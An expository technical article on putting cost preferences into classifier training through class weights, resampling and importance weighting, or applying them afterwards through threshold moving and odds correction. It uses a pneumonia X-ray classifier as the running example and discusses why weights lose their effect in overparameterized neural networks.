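# Reweighting Training Data and Objectives, and Adjusting Outputs After Training

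## What does it mean to put a preference into training, or to apply it afterwards?

Cost-sensitive learning is the part of machine learning that accounts for some errors being worse than others. Standard learning methods treat all errors as equally bad, which is wrong for many of their applications. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the examples of cancer diagnosis and airport bomb detection, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. The designer of such a system can put this preference into training, so that the model learns from data or an objective that already reflects it, or can train the model without it and adjust the outputs afterwards.

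The chest X-ray classifier in *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient running example. It gives a probability of pneumonia for each X-ray. A false alarm inconveniences a healthy patient, but a missed case can be fatal. Suppose that, under medical ethics, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and returns a probability for each class the case might belong to, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. It contains a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means choosing these numbers using examples labeled with the right answer.

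The engineer chooses them to minimize a loss function, which measures how bad a prediction is once the outcome is known. The usual one for classifiers is log loss. If the model gave pneumonia probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$ when the patient has pneumonia and $-\log(1-p)$ when the patient is healthy. For a sick patient, the loss is about 0.11 if the model predicted 0.9 and about 2.30 if it predicted 0.1. The Brier score, the squared difference between prediction and outcome, is a common alternative.

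Gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters. For each parameter, the computer calculates how steeply the average loss on a batch of examples would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss function affects training only through these slopes, but they guide every step, so changing the loss can change what the model learns from the images as well as the number it outputs.

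Log loss is smallest on average when the predicted probability is the true one, a property that will be important below. Suppose that, given the X-ray, the probability of pneumonia is $q$. The average loss from answering $p$ is then $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$. Its slope in $p$ is $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at the minimum, $p=q$. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper, or strictly proper if no other answer does equally well. The Brier score is also proper. The absolute difference between prediction and outcome is not, because at $q=0.3$ the answer that minimises its average is 0.

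A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 5 in 100 of the patients given a 0.05 have pneumonia. Fully minimising a proper loss produces calibration. But calibration alone doesn't make a model useful to a doctor. A program that ignores the X-ray and gives every patient the hospital's overall pneumonia rate is perfectly calibrated. A useful model must also be informative, meaning that its probabilities spread well away from that overall rate.

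A language model is a classifier with a very large number of classes. Given some text, it returns a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. It writes by drawing one according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model with log loss on a lot of existing text, and usually add their preferences about its answers later.

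### Four ways to express 99 to 1

Moving the decision threshold leaves training alone. Call the cost of a false alarm $c_{FP}$ and the cost of a miss $c_{FN}$. Treating a patient whose probability of pneumonia is $q$ has an expected cost of $(1-q)c_{FP}$, because the treatment is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of $q\,c_{FN}$. Treatment is the better choice whenever

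$$q \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}} = \frac{1}{1+99} = 0.01.$$

So the doctor should treat a patient who is 98 percent likely to be healthy. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the standard reference on this rule, makes the same point with credit cards, where it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate.

The costs in the formula are differences. $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of a correct all-clear for the same healthy patient, and $c_{FN}$ is the cost of a miss minus the cost of a correct diagnosis. Elkan found a mistake in the cost table of a published dataset of German loan applicants. The table lists a cost of 1 to the bank for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although refusing either leaves the bank's cash unchanged. The table gives the wrong total costs but happens to give the right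 decisions because, as Ling and Sheng show, adding a constant to both costs for one true class does not move the threshold.

Class weights put the preference into the loss function. The engineer multiplies the loss on every pneumonia image by a weight $w_1=99$ and the loss on every other image by $w_0=1$, then trains as before. A mistake on one sick patient now affects the parameters as much as the same mistake on 99 healthy ones.

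Resampling gets a similar effect by changing the data. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 X-rays show pneumonia. The engineer can duplicate each pneumonia image until the data contains 99 copies of it, or keep all the pneumonia images and only one in 99 of the rest. Deleting throws away 98,000 usable images. Ling and Sheng cite work by Zadrozny and colleagues in which duplicated cases led models to overfit, meaning they memorised the training examples and did worse on new ones. Elkan adds that the deletions must not change the make-up of the class that shrinks. If the engineer deletes mostly images from one hospital, the mix of hospitals changes as well as the proportion of pneumonia images.

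Either kind of resampling leaves this training set half sick and half healthy, because two ratios happen to match here. There are 99 healthy people for every person with pneumonia, and a missed case counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. Many engineers balance their training sets simply because one class is rare, with no cost ratio in mind. If they then treat everyone with an output above 0.5, they have still chosen a cost ratio, which is 99 to 1 at a prevalence of 1 percent. Autor and colleagues note that a 99:1 weight can come from either motive, correcting for rarity or reflecting costs.

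The last option is to train on the unchanged data, then apply a formula, described below, that raises each output by as much as weighting would have. This gives an adjusted score instead of a yes or no, which is useful if a later step requires a score.

Class weights and resampling are both forms of preference-weighted training, so if the doctors revise the cost ratio from 99 to 20, someone has to retrain the model. With post-hoc adjustment, which moves the threshold or applies a formula to the output, the revision takes a moment. The threshold, for example, becomes 1/21, just under 0.05. MetaCost, a method Pedro Domingos published in 1999, is one hybrid of the two approaches. It estimates probabilities for the training examples, relabels those examples by the threshold rule, and trains a new classifier on the new labels. It belongs with the training methods because a new cost ratio requires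 new labels and a new model.

### Why the routes agree for an ideal learner

Imagine a learner with no limits on data, size or computing time, which ends up giving, for every X-ray, the answer with the lowest expected loss. Under plain log loss that answer is $q$. Under weighted log loss the slope becomes $-w_1q/p+w_0(1-q)/(1-p)$, and setting it to zero gives

$$p=\frac{w_1q}{w_1q+w_0(1-q)}.$$

The odds of pneumonia are its probability divided by the probability of no pneumonia. Weighting multiplies the true odds by $w_1/w_0$. With weights of 99 and 1, odds of 1 to 99 become even odds, and odds of 1 to 19 become 99 to 19. For the ideal learner, only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 0.99 and 0.01 would give the same result.

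| True probability of pneumonia | Ideal output under 99:1 weights | Treat? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | no |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | yes (the borderline case) |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | yes |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | yes |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | yes |

The outputs in the middle column are no longer probabilities. A patient with a 1-in-20 chance of pneumonia gets a score of 0.84, and a doctor who read that score as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk. The engineer caused this miscalibration by choosing unequal weights, since weighted log loss is a proper loss only when the two weights are equal.

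The decisions, on the other hand, come out right. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, sets the two routes side by side. The weighted output is at least 0.5 exactly when $w_1q\ge w_0(1-q)$, which rearranges to

$$q\ge\frac{w_0}{w_0+w_1}.$$

If the weights have the same ratio as the costs, the right-hand side equals the earlier decision threshold, 0.01. Thresholding the weighted output at 0.5 then selects the same patients as thresholding the true probability at 0.01, so the two rules have the same cost.

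This holds only if the engineer applies the preference once. An engineer who trains with 99:1 weights and also lowers the cutoff to 0.01 has multiplied the odds by 99 twice, so the system will treat anyone whose chance of pneumonia exceeds about 1 in 9,800. With neither adjustment, a model at the usual cutoff of 0.5 will send home a patient with a 30 percent chance of pneumonia. If a missed case counts as 99 and a false alarm as 1, sending that patient home has an expected loss of 29.7, against 0.7 for treatment.

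### Recovering the probability

Since weighting multiplies the odds by a known number, dividing by the same number undoes it:

$$q=\frac{w_0\,p}{w_0\,p+w_1(1-p)}.$$

The inverse formula turns a weighted output of 0.84 back into 0.05. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) tested this on real networks, which are not ideal learners, in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, giving the pneumonia class 50, 90 or 99 percent of the total weight. The raw outputs matched the observed pneumonia rates only with equal weights, and the mismatch grew as the pneumonia class's weight increased. With the inverse formula applied, the outputs were close to the observed rates at all three settings.

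That is good evidence that the networks respond to weights roughly as the formula predicts, though it comes from one task and from reading plots that each show ten groups of patients. For every image, Caplin and colleagues averaged the outputs of 80 models, and they think the averaging probably explains part of the good calibration, since single deep networks tend to be overconfident. A match between outputs and rates also shows only that the corrected outputs can be read as probabilities, not whether the heavily weighted networks had learned as much about pneumonia.

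The inverse also needs the output at full precision. Weights of 99:1 squeeze every true probability above one half into the range between 0.99 and 1. If the software prints two decimals, a printed 0.99 could stand for any true probability from about 0.40 to 0.67, and a printed 1.00 for anything higher. With more than two classes and an elaborate table of costs, there may be no inverse. According to Autor and colleagues, the table must be invertible when written as a matrix. Otherwise different sets of probabilities can lead to the same output.

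### The same formula for a changed base rate

The formula also has a use unrelated to preferences. Medical researchers often run case-control studies, in which they recruit, say, equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Half the people in such a sample have the disease, so a model trained on it will predict probabilities of disease that are far too high for patients in an ordinary clinic.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule and is given by Elkan and, a year later, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. The odds of disease after seeing an X-ray are the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how much more often such an X-ray turns up among the sick than among the healthy. That multiplier does not depend on how common the disease is, so the correction only needs to replace the old starting odds with the new ones.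 If half the training set was sick and 1 percent of the clinic's patients are, the starting odds fall from 1 to 1/99, and an output of 0.84 becomes 0.05. This exactly reverses the effect of 99:1 weighting.

The formula works only if the proportions of sick and healthy people are all that differ between the study and the clinic. Sick people in the clinic must look like sick people in the study, and the same goes for healthy people. If the study recruited patients with advanced pneumonia and the clinic sees early cases, the formula will give a confident but wrong answer.

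The new base rate is often unknown, so Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the unlabelled new cases. Their procedure starts with the old rate, uses it to correct the predicted probability for each new case, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a better estimate. It then repeats these steps with the new estimate until the estimate settles. On an artificial dataset, they trained a network on two equally common classes and applied it to samples in which one class made up only 10 percent. The procedure estimated that share at 14.7 percent, but accuracy still rose from 90.1 to 93.6 percent, compared with 94.0 percent using the true share. When the classes remained equally common, the adjustment made almost no difference.

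Costs and base rates can need correcting together, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) combines both corrections in a single threshold. In the running case they cancel. Correcting for the clinic's low rate of pneumonia divides the odds by 99, because half the patients in the training set were sick, and correcting for the cost of a miss multiplies them by 99, so the doctor can apply a threshold of 0.5 to the raw output. Ling and Sheng describe priors and costs as interchangeable. The two corrections are still distinct, since one depends on how common the disease is and the other on how much a miss matters, and a hospital may well learn that it was wrong about only one of them.

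### Where a difference could come from

The algebra so far gives no reason to prefer either route. Gans concludes that if the two routes lead to different results, the cause must be what the model learned about the patients, not the formula that links the routes' outputs. This assumes that someone applies the right rule to the outputs. In practice, the results can also differ because people leave the cutoff at 0.5 when they should move it, or find a probability of 0.03 hard to act on.

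The probabilities may also be inaccurate. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold loses its guarantee when a classifier is overconfident. Some simple classifiers give probabilities that are much too extreme but still rank the cases in roughly the right order. For these, Elkan's older work offers a partial remedy, which is to find the best cutoff by testing different cutoffs on data instead of relying on the formula's 0.01.

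The early view was that weights change little about what a model learns. Elkan argued that altering the balance of a training set has hardly any effect on what Bayesian classifiers and decision trees learn. Many Bayesian classifiers build a separate description of each class, so extra copies of the pneumonia cases change the estimated base rate but not the descriptions. He made an exception for the pruning of decision trees, which can leave a tree that labels every patient healthy when pneumonia is rare. He advised training on the data as given and computing the decisions afterwards. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found something similar in one domain. Resampling, moving the threshold and changing the cost table all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the share of real cases a classifier catches against the share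 of healthy cases it wrongly flags. The methods gave different balances between the two rates, but none improved the underlying trade-off.

Those results concern small models of an older kind. In 2022, Caplin and colleagues still treated it as an open question whether reweighting changes what a model learns or only how it reports what it has learned. Autor and colleagues have since reported X-ray networks that did worse on the 99:1 objective after training on it. A real network has limited data and training time, and the weight of 99 changes which images most affect its parameters. We can't determine from the ideal learner whether a real network then learns more about pneumonia, less, or the same amount.

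## What does weighting examples cost in ordinary statistics, and when is it needed?

Weighting examples usually makes an estimate noisier, because a few examples carry much of the total weight. It can also change the answer the model would reach with unlimited data. Statisticians can calculate both effects for averages and simple regressions, but this is much harder for a neural network.

### The effective number of examples

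Suppose a hospital estimates the average age of its patients from 1,000 records. Ten of the records come from a group that the sample badly under-represents, so they get a weight of 99, and the other 990 get a weight of 1. If ages vary with variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $m$ records has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

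$$m=\frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

Here the weights add up to 1,980 and their squares to 99,000, so $m=1{,}980^2/99{,}000\approx 40$. The hospital's 1,000 records give an average only about as precise as one from 40 equally weighted records. Ten people have half of the total weight, so one unusually old patient among them will noticeably move the average.

This rule is for weighted averages, and even there it is approximate. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for survey weights, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstructed its derivation for importance sampling, a simulation method that draws from one distribution and reweights the draws to represent another. They object that the formula ignores the quantity being averaged, although the same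 weights can work well for one quantity and very badly for another. The result also never falls below 1, so it cannot show that the true variance is infinite. And because the formula uses only the weights, it counts duplicate records as if they were independent. If the hospital stored 99 copies of each of the ten heavy records instead of weighting them, the formula would give 1,980.

For a trained classifier, the effective sample size is only a guide. Suppose the ten heavy records are the pneumonia cases among 1,000 X-rays, and we want to estimate how much whiter sick lungs look than healthy ones. Every patient within a group has the same weight, so the weights cancel out of both averages. The variance of the difference is $\sigma^2(1/10+1/990)$ with or without them. A study of 20 sick and 20 healthy patients would do about as well, so the effective sample size of 40 is right, but it is due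 to the shortage of sick patients rather than the weighting. A classifier has to estimate many quantities, and weighting increases the variance of some estimates more than others.

### Weighting for a different mix of patients

The best-studied use of weights is correcting for differences between the training data and the cases the model will be used on, rather than accounting for costs. Suppose patients over 70 make up 10 percent of the training X-rays but 40 percent of the patients at the clinic that will use the model. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the probability of pneumonia given the X-ray and the patient's age is the same in both places. The base-rate correction described earlier applies instead when the share of sick patients changes but sick patients look the same as before.

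The usual remedy is importance weighting, which gives each example the weight $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the densities of input $x$ at the clinic (the target) and in the training data (the source). If the two differ only in age, the over-70s get a weight of 4 and everyone else gets 2/3. For any fixed model, the weighted training loss then equals, on average, the model's loss at the clinic. Even these mild weights halve the effective sample size.

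*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) is the classic analysis. It covers parametric models, which have a fixed list of parameters, fitted by maximum likelihood (minimising log loss). Its results are for large samples and depend on whether the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true probabilities. If the model is well specified, training with or without weights approaches the true probabilities, and training without weights has the lowest variance. If the model is misspecified, training without weights approaches the best fit for the training inputs, while importance weighting approaches the best fit for the target inputs.

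Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3* that weights can change which parameters minimize the expected loss only if the model has to accept more error at some inputs to get less at others. At every input, a model's expected log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by the KL divergence between them, which is never negative. If one parameter setting makes this excess zero at every input, it has the lowest total loss however we weight the inputs.

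### A straight line through a curve

In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) explain Shimodaira's result using a linear model fitted to a quadratic relationship. As a numerical example, suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a straight line fitted by least squares will be used only on inputs between 1 and 2. Importance weighting then gives zero weight to the half of the training data below 1.

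| Weighting | Best line | Mean squared error, 0 to 1 | Mean squared error, 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | $2x-0.67$ | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| All weight on 1 to 2 | $3x-2.17$ | 1.34 | 0.006 |

The weighted line is 16 times better where it will be used and 15 times worse elsewhere. More data won't remove this difference, because each line is already the best possible for its weighting. But if the engineer adds an $x^2$ term to the model, both weightings recover the curve, so the second weighting discards half the data without any benefit.

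Whether weighting is needed therefore depends largely on whether large modern models are well specified. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, argue that they approximately are, because they have enough parameters to represent almost anything. Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that extra capacity brings a model closer to being well specified, but note that flexible models can still be misspecified, for instance when the model can produce only smooth functions and the true function has jumps. They studied kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that fits a curve while penalising complicated ones. As the data grow, its predictions approach the best approximation to the truth that the model can produce, and in the misspecified case the weights determine which approximation is best.

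Weighting can also help when the model is well specified. Ge and colleagues report a 2023 result by Ma, Pathak and Wainwright on kernel ridge regression in this setting. If the density ratio $w(x)$ is bounded, the unweighted method attains the best possible rate of learning. If the ratio is unbounded and only its average square is finite, the unweighted method can fall short of that rate, and truncated weights restore it. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a newer weighted method that doesn't need truncation.

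Direct evidence from neural networks is limited. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project, found that weighting made little difference to the accuracy of image networks under covariate shift, but says its datasets may have been unsuitable for the test. Example weights can also lose much of their effect when a network fits its training data perfectly.

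### How large the cost can be

Ge and colleagues extended Shimodaira's result for well-specified parametric models to finite samples, and compared maximum likelihood with every possible method instead of only other weightings. Their measure is the excess risk, which is how much the model's log loss on the target exceeds the lowest its parameters allow. With $n$ training examples, and leaving out a logarithmic factor, the excess risk of plain maximum likelihood is with high probability at most a constant times

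$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})}{n}.$$

The matrix $I_S$ is the Fisher information of the training inputs, which measures how precisely they determine each parameter. $I_T$ is the same matrix for the target inputs and measures how much an error in each parameter raises the loss there. No other method can improve on this result by more than a constant factor across all nearby true parameter values. The theorems require a large enough sample, a smooth log-likelihood, a single minimum of the training loss and training inputs that carry information about every parameter, but they don't require a limit on the density ratio.

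Suppose a linear regression has ten independent standard normal inputs and noise of variance 1, and the mean of the inputs at the clinic has shifted by a distance of 2. The trace rises from 10 to 14, so plain least squares needs 1.4 times as much data as it would without the shift. With importance weighting, the 14 becomes about 677 under Shimodaira's large-sample variance formula. The weighted fit therefore needs about 48 times as many examples as the plain one to reach the same accuracy, even though a well-specified model has no bias for the weights to correct.

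Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, plain maximum likelihood can approach the wrong answer while the weighted version approaches the right one. Their guarantee for weighting requires an upper limit on the density ratio. They prove that weighting is the best possible method only for a specially constructed case, so this result is much weaker than the one for plain training.

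Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, do not assume that the model is correct. They ask how far the weighted training loss can be from the loss on the target, given weights known exactly and a loss between 0 and 1. Suppose no weight exceeds $M$ and the engineer chooses among $|H|$ candidate models using $m$ examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate $h$ satisfies

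$$R(h)\le \hat R_w(h)+\frac{2ML}{3m}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2L}{m}},\qquad L=\log|H|+\log\frac1\delta.$$

Here $R(h)$ is the loss on the target, $\hat R_w(h)$ is the weighted training loss, and $d_2$ is the average squared weight under the training distribution. As *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains, $m/d_2$ is approximately the effective sample size. The square-root term is therefore the usual sampling error, with the effective sample size in place of the actual sample size $m$.

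Cortes and colleagues still obtain a guarantee for weights with no upper limit, provided that $d_2$ is finite, no weight is zero and the family of models has limited complexity. The error term in their simplest version shrinks as $m^{-3/8}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of 4 times.

$d_2$ can be infinite. If source and target inputs are both normally distributed, it is finite only when the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In a simulation with two-dimensional inputs, Cortes and colleagues found that weighted learning succeeded quickly when this ratio was 0.75. At 0.3, the error stayed close to 50 percent even with 5,000 examples. A narrow source produces very few points in the regions that matter most for the target, and those few get very large weights. These bounds only limit how misleading the weighted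 loss can be, and they don't show that weighting beats plain training.

### When the weight depends on the outcome

The 99:1 weights in the pneumonia case depend on the diagnosis, not the image. Two patients with identical X-rays get different weights if only one is sick, so the target changes even for a well-specified model. A weight based only on the input is the same for both patients, so it cancels out of the ideal learner's formula, which still gives $q$.

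Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds as a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. If that model is correct, the 99:1 weights, which multiply the odds by 99, raise the constant by $\log 99\approx 4.6$ and do not change the ideal value of any other coefficient. Training without the weights estimates those coefficients with the lowest large-sample variance, so the engineer does better to train that way and move the threshold.

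For a misspecified model, cost weights also change where the model is accurate. If the predicted log odds are off by a small amount $e$, plain log loss rises by about $\tfrac12q(1-q)e^2$. The same error therefore costs 25 times as much for a patient with a 50 percent chance of pneumonia as for one with a 1 percent chance, although the treatment decision turns on the 1 percent patient. Under class weights, the factor $q(1-q)$ becomes

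$$\frac{w_1w_0\,q(1-q)}{w_1q+w_0(1-q)},$$

which is about 0.5 for both patients at 99:1. A model too simple to be right about everyone will then give up some accuracy on high-risk patients to be more accurate near the threshold. Moving the threshold afterwards can't provide this benefit, which is also the idea behind estimators built for one particular decision. Whether it is worth the extra noise depends on how much data there is and how badly the model fits.

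### Clipped and flattened weights

An engineer who wants some of the correction with a smaller loss of effective sample size can clip the weights, replacing every weight above a cap with the cap, or flatten them by raising each one to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits flattening to Shimodaira. For the hospital's 1,000 records, a cap of 20 raises the effective sample size from 40 to about 284. Taking square roots ($\lambda=\tfrac12$) reduces a weight of 99 to about 10 and raises the effective sample size to about 600.

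Capping the weights introduces bias. With input-based weights, the model fits a population between the training data and the clinic, which matters if the model is misspecified. With cost weights, a cap of 20 trains the model for a cost ratio of 20 to 1. The doctor can account for the rest of the preference after training by lowering the cutoff on the output from 0.5 to 20/119, or about 0.17.

The evidence on clipping is mixed. In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, clipping made no difference until the cap reached the largest 1 percent of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are real than when they come from errors in estimating the density ratio. Sorting the weights into groups of similar size and giving every example its group's average worked better, and led to faster learning than the full weights. Gogolashvili and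 colleagues proved that clipping can speed up learning, but only with a well-chosen cap.

Choosing the cap or the power is hard because the best value depends on how misspecified the model is, which the engineer rarely knows. Ordinary cross-validation tests a model on held-out training data, which has the wrong mix of patients, so the held-out errors need importance weights too. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, avoid picking a single power by fitting a linear regression at many values of $\lambda$ and averaging the fits. They use unlabelled target inputs to help estimate which average will predict best. They prove that if the linear model is correct, no such average beats ordinary least squares, which is the fit at $\lambda=0$. In that case, with a penalty that grows slowly with the sample size, their procedure puts almost all its weight on fits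 near $\lambda=0$. If the model is wrong, the procedure's error approaches that of the best possible average. Both results assume that the density ratio has an upper limit and that its estimates become accurate fast enough.

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, try to remove unnecessary variation in the weights instead of shrinking all of them. If the clinic's X-ray machine prints a different border around each image, the density ratio will reflect the border. The weights will then add variance without correcting anything relevant to pneumonia, even if the engineer knows the ratio exactly. Jiao and colleagues first train a network to compress each input into a few numbers that predict the outcome, then calculate the weights from those numbers alone. In their theory, learning is faster if the compressed version keeps everything in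 the input that bears on the outcome. If it loses some of that information, their bound includes an extra error term. On six synthetic and real datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants compared, which supports combining compression with weighting.

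## Why do weights often lose their effect in large neural networks?

Weights affect simpler models by changing which errors they make when they can't classify every training example correctly. A large neural network often has enough parameters to classify them all correctly, so it no longer has to trade some errors against others on the training data. If training continues after the network reaches this fit, the weights have less and less influence on where the boundary between the classes lies. A classifier trained with a weight of 99 on some examples can end up almost the same as one trained without weights.

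### Two patients on a line

Suppose each X-ray gives a single number $x$, the whiteness of the lungs, and the training set has one healthy patient at $x=-1$ and one sick patient at $x=1$. The model's log odds of pneumonia are $ax+b$, and both $a$ and $b$ start at zero. The decision boundary is $x=-b/a$, where the log odds are zero, and the model classifies patients to its right as sick.

Let $m$ be the model's log odds for the correct diagnosis, which is $a+b$ for the sick patient and $a-b$ for the healthy one. The log loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is very close to $e^{-m}$ when $m$ is large. Once the model classifies both patients correctly, doubling $a$ and $b$ doubles both values of $m$ and lowers the loss without moving the boundary. No finite values of $a$ and $b$ minimise the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing $a$ for as long as training lasts.

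Now give the sick patient a weight of 99. If we take the loss to be exactly $e^{-m}$ and the steps to be very small, then after training time $t$ (the number of steps times their size) we get

$$m_{\text{sick}}=\log(1+198t),\qquad m_{\text{healthy}}=\log(1+2t).$$

The weight makes the sick patient's $m$ larger than the healthy patient's, but never by more than $\log 99\approx 4.6$, while both values grow without limit. The boundary is at minus their difference divided by their sum, so as the sum grows, it moves back toward the midpoint, where it would have stayed without weights. The boundary is at $-0.43$ when $t=10$, at $-0.23$ when $t=1{,}000$ and at $-0.14$ when $t=1{,}000{,}000$. A new patient at $-0.2$ is classified as sick at $t=1{,}000$ but as healthy by $t=10{,}000$, although the engineer's preference has not changed.

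### The general result

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved the general version for linear classifiers with any number of inputs. The proof assumes that the data are separable, meaning that some linear boundary puts every training example on its correct side.

Each example contributes to the slope of the loss in proportion to roughly $e^{-m}$. An example with $m=10$ therefore contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with $m=20$. As the parameters grow, these gaps widen, and almost all of each step comes from the few examples nearest the boundary. The parameters end up pointing in a direction that depends on those examples alone. Soudry and colleagues show that this direction gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. In symbols, the parameters after $t$ steps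 are

$$\mathbf w(t)=\hat{\mathbf w}\log t+\boldsymbol\rho(t),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf w}$ gives the maximum-margin boundary and $\boldsymbol\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. A weight $w_i$ on an example turns $e^{-m_i}$ into $w_ie^{-m_i}$, which has the same effect as subtracting $\log w_i$ from $m_i$. That constant can change $\boldsymbol\rho$, but the $\log t$ term eventually outgrows it.

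*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument that applies to whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 99 is equivalent to including 99 copies of it. The copies all lie at the same point, so they don't move the maximum-margin boundary.

Deleting examples, unlike reweighting them, can move the final boundary by removing the examples nearest to it. If the training set also has a healthy patient at $-2$ and the engineer deletes the one at $-1$, the boundary moves from 0 to $-0.5$. Duplicating rare cases and deleting common ones have the same effect on the ideal learner, but they can give different results in a network that fits its training data perfectly.

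Training approaches the limit very slowly. The loss falls roughly as $1/t$, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only as $1/\log t$, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps. Weights can therefore still matter a good deal during a training run of realistic length.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the analysis to weighted examples. For separable data and a linear classifier, they proved that any weights between fixed positive limits leave the final direction and the $1/\log t$ rate unchanged. The weights do affect a constant in the bound, which is smaller when the largest weights are on the examples nearest the final boundary, so good weights can speed up training. If part of the data is not separable, the weights permanently affect the fit to that part, as they do in ordinary statistics.

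The result for neural networks is weaker. It covers networks that have no constant terms and can classify every training example correctly. As the penalty on large parameters shrinks toward zero, the margin, rescaled for the size of the parameters, approaches its largest possible value however the examples are weighted. This doesn't prove that networks trained with different weights draw the same boundary, since several boundaries may have equally wide margins.

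A network that fits its training data perfectly also differs from the well-specified model discussed earlier, which learns the true probabilities. If 2% of patients with a certain kind of image have pneumonia, the network can memorise which patients in the training set had it. Its outputs for the training patients then approach 0 or 1 instead of 0.02.

### Cats, dogs and weights of 256 to 1

The theory for linear classifiers prompted Byrd and Lipton (2018) to test real networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and repeated each with nine random starts. Training lasted 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They mainly measured the share of test images that the network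 labelled as dogs, which should rise with the weight on dogs.

The weights affected the share early in training, but after 1,000 epochs Byrd and Lipton found no clear relationship between the two. The networks had also come to agree on individual images. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine random starts for each weighting, and on average 82 percent of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label. Among networks with the same weighting and different random starts, the average agreement was 78 percent. Voting probably raised the 82 percent figure somewhat, but changing the weights by a factor of thousands evidently affected the labels no more than changing the random start.

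Weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5 percent of the training images in each class, because the network fitted the wrong labels as well. This test addressed the possibility that weights had little effect only because each image has one right answer, whatever the weights. The effect of the weights also faded with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that the theory of Soudry and colleagues does not cover.

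Several common training choices changed the result:

| Training choice | Effect of the weights at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Stopping early | Clearly present |
| L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters | Partly restored |
| Dropout, which switches off half the hidden units at random in each step | Still absent |
| Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, in a residual network | Present, but absent once they removed it |

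The two-patient example explains most of this table. A lead of 4.6 is large when the log odds are around 5 and small when they are around 50. Early stopping and L2 regularisation keep the log odds from growing that large, whereas dropout doesn't penalise large parameters. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain the batch normalisation result, since the networks that used it still produced very large log odds.

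The weight alone no longer determines how the classifier trades off one kind of error against the other. If the effect of a 99:1 ratio also depends on the L2 penalty and the number of epochs, the engineer has to tune those settings until the classifier makes the intended trade-off, and can't work them out from the medical harm each error does.

Weights don't lose their effect in every large network, and how often they do depends on how long people train. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, a pretrained language model, on deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Engineers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, but the most extreme weights kept affecting its answers for more than 100 epochs. The pneumonia networks of Caplin and colleagues also responded to their class weights, which suggests that they too were far from the perfect-fit limit.

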